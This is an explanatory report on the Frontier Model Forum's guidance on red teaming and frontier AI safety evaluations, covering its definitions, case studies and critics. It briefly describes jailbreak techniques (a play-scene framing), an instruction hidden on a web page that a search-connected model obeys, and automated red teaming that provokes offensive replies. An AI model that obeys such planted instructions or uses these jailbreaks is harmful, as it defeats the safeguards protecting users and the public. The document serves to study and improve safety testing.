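# The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on red teaming and capability assessment

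## The Frontier Model Forum and the documents it publishes

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry body through which six large AI developers publish guidance on testing their most capable models and preventing them from causing severe harm. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on July 26, 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It appears to have added no members since then, as the news items on its *Publications* page included no later admission as of September 2026.

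In October 2023 the founders appointed Chris Meserole, who had directed the AI and emerging technology initiative at the Brookings Institution, as the first executive director. They listed four purposes for the Forum in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*: advancing safety research, identifying best practices, sharing knowledge with policymakers and others, and helping to turn AI to society's biggest challenges. The last of these has since dropped out. On the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page, in its September 2026 form, the Forum has three mandates:

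- to identify best practices and support the development of standards for frontier AI safety and security;
- to advance the science of the subject;
- to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information about it.

The Forum now concentrates on large-scale risks to public safety, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks. No title on its publication list deals with bias, privacy or misinformation. When the Forum writes about testing a model for danger, it nearly always means these large-scale risks.

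### Who runs it and who pays

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organization, a US tax category that covers business leagues and chambers of commerce but not charities. It says it does not lobby, but it answers official requests for comment, and in June 2026 it gave testimony for a hearing of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity.

Member firms hold every seat on the operating board, which oversees the executive director. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* for fiscal years 2024 and 2025 lists six board members: Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind, Polina Zvyagina of Meta, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Sasha Baker of OpenAI. Going by their titles, four work in policy or public affairs (Sellitto, Larter, Zvyagina and Baker), and none has a research post. Policy staff don't necessarily write the technical material, but most of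 the board members who answer for it presumably also represent their employers to governments.

The founders also planned to bring in outsiders. Fortune (2023) reported on launch day that they planned a charter, a governance framework and an advisory board, and they promised the board again that October. In September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page still had a sentence about a global advisory board with leaders from across the field, but two years later the sentence was gone. The Forum's annual report names no such board, so the Forum either never formed one or has stopped mentioning it.

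Member firms fund the Forum through fees. Its operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, or about $500,000 per firm in the later year if the six pay equal shares. These sums are small compared with what the same firms spend on a single model. In those two years, 55% to 61% of the Forum's spending went to programs and most of the rest to administration. The separate AI Safety Fund pays for outside research with money from the four founding firms and philanthropies.

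The Frontier Model Forum's written conditions for membership are fairly demanding. A firm must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and disclose its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, as of June 2025, the firm must also give evidence of safety reviews that can delay or suspend a deployment, and of support for third-party evaluations and independent research. It must commit to taking part in workshops and to at least three years of funding. The conditions do not require members to follow the Forum's own guidance.

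### How a document comes about

Groups of experts supplied by the member firms do most of the Forum's drafting, sometimes with outsiders taking part. By June 2026, the Forum's *Updates* page listed five workstreams: AI and biology, AI and cyber, AI and nuclear risk, the security of AI systems themselves, and frontier AI frameworks.

The biology stream is the best documented. The Forum's annual report describes bi-monthly working group meetings where biosafety experts from inside and outside the firms discussed threats, evaluations, thresholds and safeguards. The Forum published three issue briefs from those meetings. One of them, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), is based on discussions among member firms and the wider biosafety community, according to the Forum. The annual report has no comparable account of who was involved in the cyber, security and frameworks streams. Outsiders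 may well have taken part in those too, but a reader can't tell how many did or what they changed.

By September 2026 the Forum had listed eighteen issue briefs, five technical reports and five public comments. An issue brief is a short document that defines terms or sets out early practices on one question. Technical reports are longer, and the Forum began the series in April 2025 to explain how a developer can put a frontier AI framework into practice. Public comments are replies to government bodies, for example to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on its draft guidance about misuse.

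A rating framework, a newer type of document, is a scale for scoring a particular finding. The Forum has released only one so far, version 1.0 of the Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the scale before then.

The documents that bear most directly on testing are these:

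| Date | Title | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | *What is Red Teaming?* | Issue brief |
| July 31, 2024 | *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* | Issue brief |
| December 20, 2024 | *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* | Issue brief |
| December 20, 2024 | *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* | Issue brief |
| February 7, 2025 | *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* | Issue brief |
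| March 18, 2025 | *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* | Issue brief |
| April 22, 2025 | *Frontier Capability Assessments* | Technical report |
| May 12, 2025 | *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* | Issue brief |
| June 18, 2025 | *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* | Technical report |
| June 30, 2025 | *Frontier Mitigations* | Technical report |
| August 4, 2025 | *Third-Party Assessments* | Technical report |
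| February 13, 2026 | *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* | Technical report |
| July 7, 2026 | *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* | Issue brief |
| November 2026 | *Jailbreak Rating Framework*, version 1.0 | Rating framework |

Nine of the fourteen documents date from between December 2024 and August 2025. Developers were then publishing the safety frameworks they had promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and the Forum was writing about how to build them while its members were doing so.

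Eight of the Frontier Model Forum's eighteen issue briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles, and the Forum also describes its longer reports as provisional. It presents *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) as an outline of current approaches that will change as capabilities advance, and on its home page it describes the report on capability assessments as a snapshot of current practice.

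### The terms the documents rely on

Computer security borrowed red teaming from military exercises. In computer security, a red team has permission to attack an organization as a real adversary would, so that the defenders can fix the weaknesses it finds. For example, a bank might hire specialists to try to reach its payment system from a stolen staff laptop. In 2023 the Forum adapted the term to mean probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure.

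A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. At the Forum's launch, the founders used the term for models in development that would exceed existing capabilities (Campus Technology, *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development*, 2023). The Forum now uses a more exact definition for membership. A model must outperform, on ordinary benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities, every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. A model released in October 2026 would qualify if it beat everything in wide use since October 2025 or earlier, even if several models released in the year before it were better. It would stop qualifying once a stronger model had been in wide use for a year. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition broad to admit more firms that could contribute.

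Lawmakers instead define frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the thresholds as 10^25 operations in EU law and 10^26 in the laws of California and New York. A model trained very well with little compute could therefore count as frontier for the Forum but fall below the legal thresholds.

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or will do, in a domain where harm is possible. Testers might put a model in a sealed copy of a company's network and record how far it gets in breaking in. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with fixed scoring, which lets people compare one model with another. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio built with money from the AI Safety Fund, has 322 questions in text and images about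 troubleshooting experiments on viruses. Many evaluations use benchmarks, but an evaluation can also be a single long exercise with no answer key.

Safeguards are measures that keep people from using a model for harm. Anthropic, for example, runs separate AI systems called classifiers alongside its model Claude Fable 5 to detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. A jailbreak is a way around safeguards that other people can reproduce. A user might get dangerous instructions that a model had refused to give by asking for a scene in a play where a character recites them, and this would be a jailbreak if it also worked for other people.

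A frontier AI framework is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. For example, a firm might promise to restrict access to any model that can break into well-defended networks on its own. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) describes the usual parts of a framework. The firm identifies the main risks, sets thresholds, assesses its models against them, adds safeguards where a model has crossed a threshold and could enable serious harm without them, and decides who in the company is responsible. Every member firm has published a framework. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve companies that have done so. Half of them (Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia) do not belong to the Forum.

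A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance in a firm's framework, at which the firm must apply more scrutiny or more safeguards. One possible threshold is the ability to guide a person with no laboratory training through making a known pathogen. In practice, a firm evaluates a model to find out whether it has reached a threshold, checks its framework for what it must do next, and then looks for jailbreaks that would defeat the safeguards it has added. Each step involves judgment, and the Forum's documents are mostly advice on how to exercise it.

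### What the guidance might be

The Forum's guidance comes from people who work for the companies that are supposed to follow it. On the day the Forum launched, Fortune reported concern that policymakers might end up with lax rules that industry had practically written. One interviewee thought policymakers, not the Forum, were responsible for preventing this. Since then, the largest developers have, if anything, taken on a larger role in setting standards. In September 2026, six companies, including Nvidia and xAI from outside the Forum, signed a voluntary White House accord and agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

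The Forum's guidance could be a standard, meaning a set of requirements that people agreed on through an open process and that someone can use to check whether a firm conforms. It could be a minimum that the member firms expect of one another, whether or not anyone else has a say. Or it could be a description of what those firms were already doing when they wrote it.

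## How the Forum defines red teaming

The Frontier Model Forum's first guidance was a definition of red teaming, published in October 2023 alongside the announcement of Meserole's appointment. The Forum said that researchers, governments and companies needed a common starting point for discussing AI safety. It called the text a first update from a technical working group and promised to build on it.

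The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* defines red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". The Forum's website still used this wording in August 2026. The paper is a few pages long, and the definition is in the introduction. The rest consists of four accounts by the founding firms of tests they had already run.

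### The definition clause by clause

The Forum doesn't explain what makes a process structured. The word presumably excludes a user casually trying to get a chatbot to swear, but it's hard to see how much else it excludes. Microsoft describes its first round of testing as open-ended and exploratory, and the Forum counts it as red teaming, so testers don't need a fixed list of questions or even a particular danger in mind. "Structured" may mean only that someone at the firm decides who or what will do the testing, arranges access to the model and uses the results, as happened in all four accounts.

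OpenAI has since used the word "structured" more narrowly. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes structured testing, in which the firm may fix the domains, threats and format of the findings in advance, from exploratory red teaming, in which it lets testers try what they like. By that usage, Microsoft's first round was red teaming but not structured.

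The Forum defines red teaming as probing "AI systems and products". A model is the trained program that turns a prompt into a reply, and a system is the model plus whatever surrounds it, such as filters, data feeds and a user interface. The Forum says red teams often look for flaws in data, infrastructure and applications as well as in the model's replies. For example, a model connected to a search engine might refuse a dangerous request from a user but obey an instruction hidden on a web page. Testers who only typed requests to the model would miss this flaw.

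However, only Microsoft's case study is about a finished product. OpenAI's experts tested versions of GPT-4 before its release, Google DeepMind tested a research chatbot, and Anthropic's experts used a model through a special interface. The phrase "systems and products" therefore has to include models on their own for the definition to cover most of the Forum's examples.

A harmful output is a single bad reply, such as an insult or a stranger's phone number, while a harmful capability is something a model can do well and reliably enough to matter. Anthropic explains in its case study that a model has to give accurate information across many separate tasks to create a serious national security risk, so one alarming reply is weak evidence of such a risk.

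The Forum does not define "infrastructural threats." The phrase probably refers to weaknesses in the computers and software that an AI system runs on, because the next sentence is about flaws in data, infrastructure and applications. It could also mean threats that AI poses to power grids or hospitals. None of the four firms reports testing for either.

The Forum's definition also doesn't include an adversary, whereas red teams in cybersecurity imitate real attackers. President Biden's executive order on AI, which followed within a week, was a little closer to the cybersecurity meaning. The order, which Ahmad and colleagues quote, defines AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, done mostly by dedicated teams using adversarial methods.

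### The four case studies

Microsoft learned of GPT-4, then an unreleased OpenAI model, in October 2022 and organized two rounds of tests. In the first, more than 20 of its experts in law, policy, engineering, security and other fields probed the raw model without any safeguards from Microsoft. They also gave a small group of national security specialists access to the model and interviewed them. The testers aimed to find as many kinds of failure as possible.

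The second round took place while Microsoft was building Bing Chat, its first product to use GPT-4. In weekly sprints, more than 50 experts tested the product's highest-priority features and risks with its safeguards in place, recorded the results and worked with the teams responsible for measurement and safeguards. They started with the risks from the first round but also found new ones, and Microsoft changed its priorities as a result.

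Microsoft doesn't name any of these risks. After Bing Chat's release in February 2023, newspapers widely reported that some users had gotten it to produce threats and declarations of love. Readers of the case study, which the Forum published eight months later, can't tell whether the 50 experts had seen such behavior.

OpenAI began recruiting outsiders to test GPT-4 in August 2022 and ended up with 41 researchers and professionals. Their fields ranged from fairness and disinformation to chemistry, nuclear risk, law and health care. OpenAI chose the fields based partly on the risks of earlier models and partly on what users increasingly wanted to do. The experts had access to early versions of GPT-4 and to versions with unfinished safeguards, so they could test the safeguards too. OpenAI says it then reduced the risk in many areas, that some risks remained, and that the exercise was not a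 comprehensive evaluation. It refers readers to the GPT-4 system card, a report on the model's risks and testing, for the findings.

Google DeepMind's case study has no human testers. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one language model to find faults in another, in three stages:

1. A "red" model makes up test questions.
2. The target model answers them. In this case it was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.
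3. A classifier, here a smaller model trained to recognize offensive dialogue, picks out the bad replies.

For the basic version, the researchers gave the red model only the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list. They then looked for other harms and found that the chatbot copied 13 words in a row from its training data in 1,709 replies. When the red model asked for phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one, and some of the numbers belonged to real people or to helplines unrelated to the conversation.

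DeepMind presents the method as an addition to human testing, since human testers find only what they think to try. The two approaches seem to find different things. About 36% of the questions that paid testers wrote in an earlier project were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the red model's basic questions, so the red model was better at showing how a chatbot could go wrong after a harmless question.

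Anthropic's case study is about biological weapons. The firm and outside experts first identified the threats to worry about, the obstacles that currently stop people from carrying them out, and the tasks that would show a model could remove those obstacles. The experts then probed the model, and Anthropic used what they found to build repeatable tests and safeguards. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts over six months in 2023. It taught them to jailbreak the model and gave them an interface without the monitoring that applies to the public.

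They found that the model could sometimes give detailed, accurate, expert-level information, though rarely in most of the areas they studied. Anthropic worried that future models without safeguards could speed up the misuse of biology within two to three years.

Anthropic had already described the project in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which it published on the day the Forum launched. In that post, Anthropic thought its models' effects on biological misuse were "likely small today", though growing fairly fast, and it wanted new, impartial third parties to carry out national security evaluations. The Forum's version omits both points. Omitting the call for third parties is the more significant change, because it was the only proposal that would have given outsiders a permanent role.

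### The figure of 500,000

Perez and colleagues at DeepMind put 500,000 basic questions to a chatbot, and a classifier marked 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. The Frontier Model Forum wrongly reports that DeepMind's methods together produced about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies, a figure about 27 times too high.

The paper's other experiments don't account for the difference. A second run of 500,000 questions with a smaller red model produced about 21,500 offensive replies, a rate of 4.3%. The two runs together produced roughly 40,000, in line with the "tens of thousands" in the paper's abstract. The Forum's summary probably reports the number of questions asked as the number that drew offensive replies.

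The Forum's summary is also too generous to the more elaborate methods. It credits them with making the questions harder for the chatbot while keeping them diverse. One method did this by showing the red model examples of earlier questions, mostly ones that had worked. The share of offensive replies rose from 3.7% to 7.7% with little loss of variety. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the red model for provoking offensive replies, raised the share to as much as 42.3%, but the questions became repetitive. At that point, 78% of them contained the word "invisible", for example by asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

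None of this affects the definition. But the Frontier Model Forum evidently didn't check this summary against the paper, which was public and came from a member firm's laboratory. The wrong figure was still on the Forum's website in August 2026, after almost three years.

### What the brief recommends and what it leaves out

The brief gives most of its advice implicitly, through case studies, and has no list of recommendations. Microsoft comes closest to giving an instruction when it concludes that developers need to test both the base model and the products built on it. Testing the base model shows broadly what could go wrong, and testing a product shows which problems remain in a particular use after the firm has added safeguards.

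The Forum also describes red teaming as a cycle in which testers find problems, colleagues measure how common they are, the firm adds safeguards, and everyone checks whether the safeguards work. The cycle depends on turning findings into repeatable measurements. Microsoft used its testers' examples as seeds for larger test sets, and Anthropic built quantitative tests from what its experts learned. This seems right to me as far as it goes, because a red team's discovery doesn't by itself show how often a problem occurs.

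A firm that wanted to follow the brief would not learn from it how many testers to use, how long to give them, what access they need or what to publish afterward. The four firms don't supply a pattern either, since each one reports different things:

| Firm | Testers | Time | Safeguards during the test | Findings in the brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Over 20, then over 50, plus a small national security group | Weekly sprints, number of weeks not given | None from Microsoft, then those of Bing Chat | No specific risks |
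| OpenAI | 41 outsiders | Recruiting from August 2022, hours not given | Early versions, and versions with unfinished safeguards | No specific risks |
| Google DeepMind | A language model | Not given | Not given | Types of harm and a wrong total |
| Anthropic | Number not given | Over 150 hours in six months | No monitoring or enforcement | General conclusions about biology |

In September 2023, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, held a workshop on red teaming to inform the UK government. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks from AI foundation models* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023), which summarises the workshop, reports that the field used the term "red teaming" loosely. It says the field needed shared terms, as well as shared norms on whom to involve, how to run the exercise and how to share the findings. The summary came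 out a week after the Forum's brief, which defines red teaming but offers none of those norms.

Along with the brief, the Frontier Model Forum announced that it was developing a way for AI developers to report vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities to one another. It also promised to build on the brief, but none of its later documents most directly about testing has "red teaming" in its title.

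### Does the definition exclude anything?

It helps to try the definition on tests that many people would call something else.

The wording of the Forum's definition covers benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which is structured and meant to identify a harmful capability. The word "probing" might exclude them if it means that testers adapt to the replies they get, but the Forum counts the work of DeepMind's red model as red teaming, even though the model wrote its basic questions without seeing any replies. The Forum probably didn't mean to include benchmarks, since its introduction treats large-scale measurement as something that follows red teaming.

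In a novice trial, people without training attempt a dangerous task, some with a model and some without, and researchers compare the results. Anthropic ran a small one in biology with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Novices with the model did somewhat better than those without it, but even the best plan had mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. Under the Forum's definition, this trial is red teaming, although nobody in it was attacking anything and Anthropic reported the conclusions of its "expert red-teaming" separately.

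Public bug bounties, where a firm pays anyone who finds a flaw, probably count as well, because they have rules and a defined scope and the Forum sets no conditions on who may take part. Ahmad and colleagues also count bounties and public challenges as red teaming, but list safety benchmarks as a separate tool. The definition is less helpful when a firm collects jailbreaks that users posted online unprompted, because the collecting might be structured even though nobody organized the probing.

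The Forum's definition of red teaming includes looking for infrastructural threats to an AI system, so a firm could describe the routine security testing of its servers as AI red teaming. For example, it could hire specialists to run a penetration test, an authorized attempt to break into a computer system, on the servers that store its model. Some writers on computer security would not call this red teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which red teaming means modeling an adversary and mapping weaknesses from its point of view, whereas penetration testers simply try to find the weaknesses.

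The definition excludes a mathematics exam for a model, which is not a search for harm, and monitoring users after a release, which is not probing. But it barely separates red teaming from any other organized safety test. Requiring testers to act as adversaries would exclude the benchmark and the novice trial, and probably also Microsoft's first round, which was more an exploration of what GPT-4 could do than an attack on it. The definition is probably so broad because the Forum had to fit four quite different exercises under one term.

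Within months, Google, a founding member of the Forum, told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that people often used "red-teaming" as a "catch-all" for AI safety testing. Google called this confusing and potentially counterproductive, according to Feffer and colleagues' analysis of the comments NIST received.

The vagueness of "red teaming" matters because governments and firms rely on the term. The executive order mentioned red teaming eight times and told federal agencies to develop guidelines for it. If a rule requires red teaming and the term covers every safety test, a firm can comply by running whichever test is cheapest or least likely to embarrass it. Hicks and colleagues report a related worry from their workshop, that red teaming alone is not a way to govern AI and any mandate should cover risk management as a whole instead of one method.

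### What the critics would change

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined six red-teaming exercises, including the four in the Forum's brief. The firms had different goals, used different kinds of testers and published different amounts. Specific examples of harmful behavior were public in only half the cases. Every exercise found problems, but none led a firm to withhold its model. The researchers doubt that a firm's own team would ever recommend blocking a release, given its conflict of interest, and note that outsiders who might do so usually cannot enforce it.

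They conclude that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much. They don't reject the practice, though, and say that in every case it revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They relied on public information, so the firms may have done better work in private.

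They propose questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. A firm would state which model version it is testing, what threat it has in mind, what counts as success, who is on the team and why, what resources the testers have, and who is responsible for fixing the problems they find. Its report would cover at least the resources used, the results measured against the original goals, the steps taken in response, and any other evaluations of the same model.

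None of the Forum's four case studies meets that minimum. Anthropic gives the hours but not the number of experts, Microsoft gives the number of experts but not the hours, and no firm gives the cost. Of all the proposals, this one would probably do the most for the least effort. Readers could see what each firm had done even if the firms still disagreed about what red teaming is.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University wants to change the tests themselves. Its 2025 proposals draw on a December 2024 workshop where participants agreed there were no best practices for red teaming. CSET thinks the line between red teaming and elicitation, which tries to bring out the most a model can do, is particularly unclear. It also warns against treating red teaming as a guarantee, because testers can show that a model has a weakness but can't show that it has none.

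If the purpose is to test safeguards, CSET suggests always including a version of the model without them, so that testers can compare the two. Microsoft tested both an unprotected GPT-4 and a protected Bing Chat, but with different numbers of people and different aims, so its results can't show how much the safeguards helped.

CSET also suggests better metrics, such as edit distance, which counts the edits needed to turn one piece of text into another (one for "cat" to "cart"). Researchers could use it to compare the prompts that defeat the safeguards on successive versions of a model. It would be a rough guide at best, since translating a request into another language changes nearly every character but takes almost no effort.

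CSET also proposes that testers regularly examine whole systems, because one exercise captures a model only at one moment. It wants a body such as NIST to collect and publish best practices, and suggests that legal liability for harm might give firms a reason to test more thoroughly. CSET admits that liability wouldn't necessarily make firms more open, and that the harm from a model's output is hard to quantify. A list from NIST would differ from the Forum's brief in an important way, because the firms would no longer decide what went into it.

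OpenAI's later account covers much of what the brief omits. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI chooses outside testers, what instructions and interfaces it gives them, and how it asks them to record their findings. A typical record has the prompt, the reply, the type of harm, and a risk rating with reasons.

The advice on which version of a model to give testers is especially useful. A model without safeguards can reveal risks early, but it may be hard to use and may not show everything it can do. A model with partial safeguards lets testers check its refusals, but it won't behave like the product that users get. Testing after release is the most realistic, but by then the public has the model. The Forum could have included this advice in its brief, since at least two of the four exercises involved these choices.

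The account also shows how OpenAI turned testers' findings into a measurement. Testers of DALL-E 3, its image generator, found gaps in how the system handled misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI used some of their prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 write many more, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or sufficiently rewrote requests that broke its policies.

The drawbacks get more attention than they do in the Forum's brief. Red teaming is expensive, the material can distress testers, and a published jailbreak can help people misuse a model. Testers who see a model early may also gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business. As models improve, fewer people will know enough to judge how dangerous an expert-level answer is.

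OpenAI sets no minimum number of testers or hours, and it leaves firms to choose what to disclose. It goes further than the Forum on one point, since Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways of holding someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. In the Forum's brief, the firm that runs the exercise also decides what the results mean.

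## Red teaming among other safety evaluations

The Forum's 2023 definition of red teaming covers almost any organized search for harm in an AI system. Within fourteen months, the Forum had adopted "safety evaluation" as its general term and treated red teaming as one method among several. The newer scheme also separates tests of a model's capabilities from tests of its safeguards, a distinction the 2023 case studies mostly did not make.

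### The six recommendations of July 2024

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* makes six recommendations for testing a model for any type of risk. The Forum compiled them from interviews and workshops with safety experts at its member firms. None of the six recommendations mentions red teaming by name.

Evaluators should involve experts in the relevant field from the design of a test to the interpretation of its results. For example, a software engineer writing questions about viruses might test textbook facts, while a virologist would know which practical problems stop beginners. Where scientists disagree about a risk, the Forum recommends including a range of views.

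Safety evaluations should cover systems as well as models. For example, a chatbot may have a filter that deletes dangerous answers. Testing the finished chatbot shows what users can get from it, while testing the underlying model shows what they could get if the filter failed.

The Forum suggests considering marginal risk, meaning the danger a system adds to what people can already do. For example, if a user asks a system how to make explosives and a web search would give the same instructions, the system adds little risk. The Forum thinks absolute risk can matter more for other problems, such as bias, where it may be more important to know whether a system is biased at all than how it compares with the alternatives.

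A small change in wording can change a model's answer, so evaluators should try several prompts for each task. The Forum's example compares a question about making an explosive device with one about homemade fireworks. This isn't a very good example, because the two questions are about different things and a model might well be right to treat them differently. A better one would be the same question with and without technical terms.

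The Forum's recommendation closest to red teaming is to evaluate both intended use and adversarial exploitation. A patient who honestly asks about combining two medicines might get a dangerously wrong answer, while a poisoner might pose as a pharmacist to get an accurate one. Testers who imitated only the poisoner would miss the wrong answer given to the patient.

Firms can be transparent about a test without publishing all of it. For example, a firm could publish 20 questions from a test of 200 and hide the rest. Outsiders could then judge the quality of the questions, but the hidden ones couldn't leak into the training data of later models and spoil the test.

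All six are sensible, but a firm could hardly fail to meet them. It could try two wordings of each question and say it had accounted for prompt sensitivity, and it only has to "consider" measuring marginal risk. The Forum promised more detailed briefs.

### Methods and objectives

In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum published two taxonomies on the same day, a general one and one for biology. The general one, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, sorts the tests that firms run before a release by method and by objective.

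The safety evaluation methods are benchmarks, red-teaming exercises and controlled trials. A controlled trial compares people with access to a model to people without it, while the other two examine the model itself. The Forum took its definition of red teaming from President Biden's executive order instead of using its own. It added that red teaming usually differs from capability evaluations in how far the testers simulate a particular attacker.

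The newer definition of red teaming fixes much of what was wrong with the 2023 one by excluding benchmarks and novice trials. But the Forum never withdrew the 2023 definition, so a firm can cite whichever suits it.

The Forum also distinguishes three objectives.

A maximal capability evaluation measures the most a model can do before the firm adds safeguards, so that the firm knows which safeguards it needs. The Forum says it usually takes place after instruction fine-tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Testers can use every available tool, including further training and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use other programs or work through a task in many steps.

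The Forum wants these tests to assume a specific attacker. Someone who abuses a model through its programming interface has fewer options than someone who has stolen the model, and even the thief may lack the data or computing power to train it much further. The Forum advises against assuming an adversary with unlimited resources. This is reasonable, but it means that "maximal" refers to the most that the assumed attacker could get, so a firm that assumed a weak attacker would find a low maximum.

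A safeguard evaluation measures what harmful output a model still produces with its safeguards in place. Testers mainly vary their prompts, and firms are more likely to automate these evaluations so that they can repeat them. The Forum recommends repeating them whenever the firm changes the safeguards or the mix of training data, trains the model further, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system. Some of these evaluations look for jailbreaks that work on any subject, while others cover one subject, such as whether a model will help someone create a new pathogen.

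An uplift study measures how much a model helps people. Researchers might ask two groups to complete steps of a laboratory protocol, giving one group a model and the other only web search. The difference between the groups' results indicates the marginal risk.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) later subdivided tests of dangerous capabilities into relative, bottleneck and threat simulation assessments.

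### Why the same result can mean different things

Suppose biology experts ask two versions of a model the same 50 dangerous questions. The version without safeguards gives useful help with 40 of them, and the finished product with 2. Of the 40 useful answers the safeguards needed to block, they let 2 through. If the firm published only the finished product's result, the model would look nearly harmless, but anyone who found a good jailbreak might get the other 38 answers.

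In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, outside researchers McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for how developers report chemical and biological benchmarks. They warn that a firm can make a model look less dangerous than it is by reporting only results with safeguards applied. They want each report to state the exact model version and which safeguards were active.

Failures are harder to interpret than successes. If the experts had gotten help with only 2 questions from the version without safeguards, the model might lack the knowledge, or the experts might not have known how to bring it out. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says in *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) that a low score helps rule out a capability only if the test could have detected it and the testers elicited the model's abilities adequately.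 A refusal from a model with safeguards is evidence about the safeguards, not about what the model knows.

Even a change of settings can alter a score. NTI gives the example of running a model at "high" instead of "max" reasoning effort, a setting that evaluators don't always report. Two teams could therefore publish different results for the same model without either making a mistake.

In the 2023 case studies, Microsoft's first round was close to a maximal capability evaluation, and the Bing Chat round was a safeguard evaluation. Anthropic's biology project is harder to classify. Anthropic taught its experts to jailbreak the model, so the model presumably still refused some requests. The experts learned something about the model's knowledge when they got a good answer, but otherwise they may not have known whether the model lacked the knowledge or was still refusing.

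### The biological taxonomy

The Frontier Model Forum drew on outside experts in AI and biology as well as its members for the *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. It has two dimensions, method and domain. The methods are the same as in the general taxonomy, and the four domains are:

- scientific knowledge, meaning general facts and concepts in biology;
- scientific reasoning, such as reviewing literature or interpreting a graph;
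- hazardous biological knowledge, meaning the detailed knowledge that someone would need for a particular step in creating a biological threat;
- automated processes, where the model carries out steps itself instead of telling a person how to.

The Forum divides the hazardous knowledge domain into six steps: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification. The domain includes tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that lets a scientist work out why an experiment has failed.

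The Forum treats red teaming as a method, so a firm can use it in any of the four domains. The Forum describes it as dynamic, adversarial and interactive, and says humans generally do it. It probably suits hazardous knowledge best, because an expert can ask follow-up questions until it's clear whether a model understands a problem or is repeating something it has read. For general knowledge, a benchmark is cheaper and easier to repeat.

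The Forum's appendix lists 18 publications that document or mention biological evaluations, though the Forum doesn't claim the list is complete. The Forum classifies 12 as including benchmarks, 6 as including red teaming and 6 as including controlled studies, with some counted more than once. The two that used only red teaming are from 2023, and the four from 2024 that used red teaming all combined it with another method. The sample is small, but it fits the Forum's view that red teaming finds problems and other methods measure them. The list omits Anthropic's biology project, which the Forum had presented as a model case a year earlier.

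### What firms should tell and to whom

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sorts the details of a biological evaluation by who should see them.

| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, field, general method, testers' backgrounds, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks |
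| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results\*, how testers enhanced the model\* |
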